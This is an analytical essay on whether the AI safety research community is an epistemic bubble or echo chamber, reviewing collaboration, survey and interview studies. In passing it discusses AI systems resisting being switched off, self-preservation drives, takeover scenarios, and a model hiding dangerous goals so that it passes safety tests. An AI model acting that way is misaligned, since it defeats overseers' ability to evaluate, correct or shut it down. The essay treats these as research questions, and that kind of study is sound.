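Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes two conditions that people often confuse. Members of an epistemic bubble don't hear some relevant outside voices, often by accident. For example, someone whose friends are all clever professors of aesthetics may hear all about new opera but not that the country is sliding into fascism. Members of an echo chamber may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them.

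By his definition, members of an echo chamber trust one another far more than they trust outsiders. They maintain this gap by treating outsiders as unreliable, dishonest or malicious, and by building up one another's credibility. To belong, members must accept certain core beliefs, including the reasons for distrusting outsiders.

The two conditions need different remedies. A person in a bubble can get out by hearing what they have missed, but a person in an echo chamber already has an explanation for why outsiders disagree. Outside criticism can even strengthen the group's beliefs. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control everybody else and will make them call the group a cult. When outsiders do call it a cult, the leader seems to have predicted correctly. By Bayes' rule, the followers should not become more confident in the ghosts, because outsiders would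 say the same thing if there were none.

Members of an echo chamber needn't be stupid or lazy, and their distrust may even be justified. An opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany had good reason to distrust most of what other people said. *There is no fresh air*, by Carey and Ventham, argues that even this strict definition fits almost every group. Chemistry students, for example, share core beliefs about science, reinforce them every day, and would probably assume that a classmate who rejected them had been watching bad videos.

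Meredith Sheeks takes the opposite view in *The myth of the good epistemic bubble* (2022), arguing that bubbles and echo chambers are always a problem for people who want the truth, and that these people should try to get out. But even if Sheeks is right, a label that also fits a chemistry department won't help much in deciding how far to trust a claim about AI. It is more useful to ask whether members distrust outsiders because those outsiders have been unreliable, or just because they are outsiders.

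Nguyen also warns about agreement among people chosen because they agree. If someone picks advisers who like the Paleo diet, their unanimous support for it means very little, even if each of them reached that view alone, without the copying that occurs in an information cascade. A training programme that admits mostly people who worry about AI creates the same problem.

### What each hypothesis predicts

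| Test | Ordinary speciality | Epistemic bubble | Echo chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who works with whom | Mostly insiders, with some outside partners | Almost only insiders | Mostly insiders, though contact with outsiders is possible |
| Who knows whose arguments | Members can state the main objections fairly | Members haven't heard them | Members know them, often in a weak form with a reply attached |
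| Variety of views | Wide, including on basic questions | Wide on familiar questions, with blind spots | Narrow on the core beliefs and on whom to trust |
| How dissenters fare | People argue with them | People seldom meet any | People stop trusting them on everything |
| Contrary evidence | Changes minds | Changes minds once it arrives | Changes nothing, or strengthens the belief |

The first test can't distinguish a bubble from an echo chamber, because members of either may work mainly with one another. The last two tests can distinguish them, but are the hardest to carry out.

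### Who works with whom

The largest study of collaboration, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compares AI safety with AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as biased hiring software. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then an AI model to find the 6,442 that were about safety or ethics. They scored each author by the share of safety keywords among all the safety and ethics keywords in that person's papers, from 0 for pure ethics to 1 for pure safety.

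They then drew a network that joined any two people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Of these ties, 83.1% joined two people of the same kind, a share called homophily.

That figure depends heavily on what happens to the mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties are with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties are with other ethics researchers. The three percentages fit together only if every tie is within safety (s), within ethics (e) or between the two (b). Out of every 100 ties,

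$$\frac{s + e}{s + e + b} = \frac{47 + 36}{47 + 36 + 17} = 0.83$$

The calculation either leaves out every tie with a mixed author, meaning someone who has written about both safety and ethics, or assigns each mixed author to one side. Leaving out those ties would remove the people most likely to connect the two fields. If authors paired up at random, about three quarters of all ties would involve at least one mixed author. Assigning mixed authors to a side would mean that many "safety" researchers had also written about ethics. Either way, the paper's claim that over four in five collaborations join people "exclusively focused" on one field is too strong.

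The gap between the fields is still real, since random pairing would put only about 51% of the ties within a group. But people write papers with others who study the same problems, so any two specialities would show some separation. Heart specialists mostly publish with other heart specialists, and people don't take this as evidence that they shut out kidney specialists. To show that safety and ethics are unusually far apart, someone would have to calculate the same percentage for other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics.

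Roytburg and Miller also say in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the table behind this claim is about authors. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that 88.1% of them ran through the best-connected 5% of people. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Almost all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, and would exist without any divide between safety and ethics.

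Another result, in the appendix to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, makes the divide look smaller. A chain of at most five steps connects 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. Random labels would give 21.5%, so the fields are further apart than they would be by chance. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers is only 15.0%, so they are, on average, slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

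The study also misses much of the community because it excludes forum posts and preprints, where many members publish. Its keywords for safety include "explainability", "testing" and "out-of-distribution", so a paper on how an image classifier performs on unfamiliar photographs could count as safety even if it had no connection to the community.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) covers the community more directly, because it includes papers from 35 organisations and groups, among them MIRI, METR and Redwood Research. It compares the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers. Words about racial disparity and facial recognition were typical of the ethics papers, while words about catastrophe and adversarial attacks were typical of the safety papers. But researchers in both fields worried about opaque models, unreliable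 benchmarks and weak governance, and their abstracts have become more alike over the years. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that some of the recent convergence comes from researchers using the same AI writing tools.

Neither study shows whether safety researchers read work from other fields, or what they think of it. Someone could find out by collecting members' forum posts and preprints, counting how often they cite outside critics, and checking whether they answer the critics' arguments or only comment on the critics.

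### Who knows whose arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts how well they knew various ideas and how much they worried about catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a large machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. People interested in AI safety were probably more likely to answer.

Many of them didn't know the community's basic ideas. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried also tended to be the least familiar with these ideas. Of those who were very familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved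 AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

The 15% is only about four people. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

Safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about standard machine learning, particularly harder topics such as Markov random fields, a way of modelling dependencies among many variables. This is weak evidence, because the survey reached only about ten safety researchers, mostly through the Cambridge fellowship that paid for it. The published averages of their opinions are all multiples of one-seventh, so those probably come from seven people.

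#### Ignorance or selection

Field suggests that some experts may be sceptical because they don't know the research, which implies that they would worry more once they had learned it. But people who know the research could be more worried than those who don't even if reading it changed nobody's mind. Suppose that 40 of 100 worried AI researchers read up on AI safety but only 10 of 100 unworried ones do, and that none of them changes their mind. Of the 50 who did the reading, 80% are worried, compared with 40% of those who didn't.

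Most of the people who then take jobs in AI safety are worried readers, which widens the gap between safety researchers and everyone else. Selection could also explain the difference in machine learning knowledge, if people interested in the long-term future spend less time on the details of current systems.

The survey included an experiment that could help separate the two explanations. Field randomly gave each person one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. This doesn't support the ignorance theory, but it hardly refutes it, because only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, and people learn much less from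 a few minutes' reading than from studying a subject.

Knowing the community's terms is also different from knowing its arguments. Most respondents didn't know the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Those who agreed may have reached that view without reading any of the community's work.

The survey's main limitation is that it measures whether outsiders know the community's arguments, when a test for an echo chamber should measure whether members know the outsiders' arguments. The economist Bryan Caplan has proposed a good way to check this. Members would write the critics' case as persuasively as they could, and critics would try to tell these essays from ones by real critics. If they couldn't, that would show that members understand the objections. The closest anyone has come to this test is the 2023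 adversarial collaboration, in which each side summarised the other's arguments well, but only after spending weeks learning them.

### How varied views are inside

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more disagreement than an outsider might expect. The most common account of an AI catastrophe was that a system with the wrong goals would take control of the world. Seven people accepted this to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be much like the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. On policy, seven wanted regulation, two were unenthusiastic, and three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake.

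Some of these disagreements were about basic assumptions. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, said much of the reasoning behind the takeover story had failed, because language models usually understand what a person means by a short request. He thought AI might still take over if a human told it to. Nora Belrose, another alignment researcher, put the chance of a takeover at about 1%. She worried more about extreme inequality, which she gave a chance of about 5%. She wanted companies to release more of their models openly, which others in the community consider dangerous.

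At least eight of the 17 said the community was too insular, and at least four said its members didn't think for themselves enough. Nine said it relied too much on abstract arguments. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, the safety nonprofit that published the interviews, said the community might well have done the world harm. In an echo chamber, people who talked like this would risk their standing, but these were senior people speaking under their own names. Their complaint about insularity fits a bubble better than an echo chamber. But members of this community also admire self-criticism, so some may have found the complaint easy to make.

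The interviews can't show how common any of these opinions is. McLean chose people partly for the diversity of their views and counted an opinion only when someone brought it up, so "two rejected it" means at least two did. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised the organisation. MIRI's staff include some of the strongest believers in the takeover story, so the sample probably makes the community look more sceptical of that story than it is.

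Everyone interviewed also accepted to some extent that AI threatens humanity's future. This is the obvious candidate for a core belief, and interviews with people who share it can't show whether someone who gave it up would still belong. But Belrose's 1% estimate suggests that members don't have to think a takeover is likely.

The belief is also fairly common outside the community. In AI Impacts' survey, the median answer from 2,704 machine learning researchers was a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Some of them must have got the idea from the community's books and papers, so their answers aren't independent confirmation. But members of an echo chamber learn to distrust outsiders, and here many outsiders partly agree with the community.

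### How dissenters fare

Researchers around Epoch AI are the clearest case of a group that disagreed with common views in the community. They expected slower progress, were more optimistic about alignment and worried about too much regulation. Coefficient Giving still funded most of Epoch's work. Three of the researchers, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, left in 2025 to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Some community members condemned the move, but they were objecting to a plan to speed up AI, not just to an opinion.

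Members disagreed about Epoch in one LessWrong discussion. One praised it for building its own intellectual culture, because opinions about AGI elsewhere seemed suspiciously alike. Another replied that it was hard to respect a research centre that was so obviously wrong, and a third suspected that the researchers had talked themselves into late dates for AGI so that they could work on exciting technology. Both critics attacked the researchers' competence or motives, as one would expect in an echo chamber. But others defended Epoch, and Barnett himself joined in, pointing out that he had moved towards earlier dates a few years before.

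One commenter noticed that most of Epoch's opinions were new answers to questions that people around MIRI and LessWrong had asked first. A community can tolerate a lot of disagreement about the answers to its questions and still ignore people who would ask different ones.

Other dissenters have done reasonably well. Quintin Pope won a prize from the community's largest funder for attacking one of its standard arguments. McLean still counted Turner and Belrose as experts when choosing whom to interview. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers is weak evidence about how the community treats dissenters, because a company fired them.

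These examples all involve people who stayed visible. A junior researcher who lost a mentor's support after expressing doubts, and then left for another field, wouldn't appear among them. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, told McLean she suspected that rationalists had kept the field closed on purpose, and remembered people complaining that too many stupid or irrational newcomers were arriving. If she is right, some dissenters never get far enough into the field for anyone to record what happened to them.

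LessWrong's public voting record would allow a better test. A researcher could find members who announced that they were less worried about AI and compare the votes on their posts about unrelated subjects, such as statistics or history, before and after the announcement. If readers voted the later posts down more than similar posts by other members, they would be punishing the person and not just disagreeing with the opinion. The researcher should do the same for members who announced that they were more worried, in case readers dislike any such announcement.

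### Whether contrary evidence moves people

Evidence clearly changes members' minds about dates and methods. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Researchers have also become much keener on experiments. Evan Hubinger told McLean that MIRI's older theoretical work had made sense when there were no capable general-purpose models to test, but that the best work was now all empirical.

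It is harder to say whether evidence can change members' minds about the danger itself. The concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration lowered its forecasts only a little. But nobody has yet found evidence that should settle the question for either side, so the small change doesn't prove that the group is closed-minded.

Critics worry more specifically that members can explain away any reassuring evidence. If a model behaves badly in a test, members can conclude that it is dangerous, and if it behaves well, they can say it may be hiding its intentions. The second response isn't absurd, since a model that was good at deception might well pass the test. But by Bayes' rule, if failing the test makes it more likely that a model is dangerous, passing must make it less likely, even if only slightly.

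Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals, and thinks a harmless model would misbehave in a certain test 10% of the time.

| How often a dangerous model would misbehave | Chance of danger if it misbehaves | Chance of danger if it behaves |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 12% |
| 15% | 27% | 19% |

Someone who thinks dangerous models hide well, as in the second row, can fairly say that good behaviour proves little, but then so does bad behaviour. A person who becomes much more worried after a bad result and no less worried after a good one is making the same kind of mistake as Nguyen's cult members. A funder could check for this mistake by asking researchers, before a major test, what probability they would give after each possible result.

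Members can also readily explain outsiders' disagreement by saying that the outsiders haven't read enough. Rationalists talk of "inferential distance", the number of steps a listener has to learn before an argument makes sense, and LessWrong encourages new users to read its basic texts before they comment. This is sensible advice in any technical subject, but it can also become an excuse for ignoring criticism, because the critic can always read more. Field's survey could easily serve as another excuse. The fair way to use it is to look for sceptics who have read the arguments and give their views more weight than those of sceptics who haven't. The sceptics in the 2023 study had spent weeks on the arguments, so unfamiliarity can't explain their doubts.

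### The results together

| Test | Result | Strength of the evidence | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who works with whom | 83.1% of the ties counted are within safety or within ethics; chance would give about 51% | Good for a gap between the fields, weak for the community itself | Ordinary specialisation, and a broad definition of "safety" |
| Who knows whose arguments | Less worried AI experts know fewer safety concepts | Weak | Worried people are more likely to read about safety |
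| Variety of views | Experts disagree about takeover, regulation and a pause, but all see some existential risk | Good for the existence of disagreement, poor for how common it is | McLean chose people partly for their varied opinions |
| How dissenters fare | Well-known dissenters kept their funding or their audience, though some members questioned their motives | Weak | Those who suffered most may have left unnoticed |
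| Contrary evidence | Members revise their dates and methods, and have moved less on the danger itself | Moderate for dates, weak for the danger | No decisive evidence about the danger has arrived |

### The same tests for the critics

Critics of the community don't form a single group, and only AI ethics has comparable data. Its researchers keep to their own field about as much as safety researchers do, with 68.2% of their ties inside the field compared with 73.5% for safety. When Roytburg and Miller instead linked papers that shared an author, 61.6% of ties in ethics stayed within the field, compared with 46.5% in safety. Anyone who takes these percentages as proof that AI safety is an echo chamber has to conclude the same about AI ethics.

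Nobody has surveyed how well the critics know the community's arguments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe caricatures on both sides, including that everyone in AI safety puts the far future above everything else and that AI ethics is only about algorithmic fairness. They also describe people discrediting opponents by accusing the founders of AI safety of bad intentions or by dismissing work on ethics as not technical or grand enough.

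Some critics also explain every warning from an AI company as a sales pitch, which protects their view from contrary evidence. They can treat a more alarming warning as a stronger pitch, so nothing a company reports could count as evidence of danger. Narayanan, by contrast, has named developments that would change his mind, so readers can check whether he changes it if they occur.
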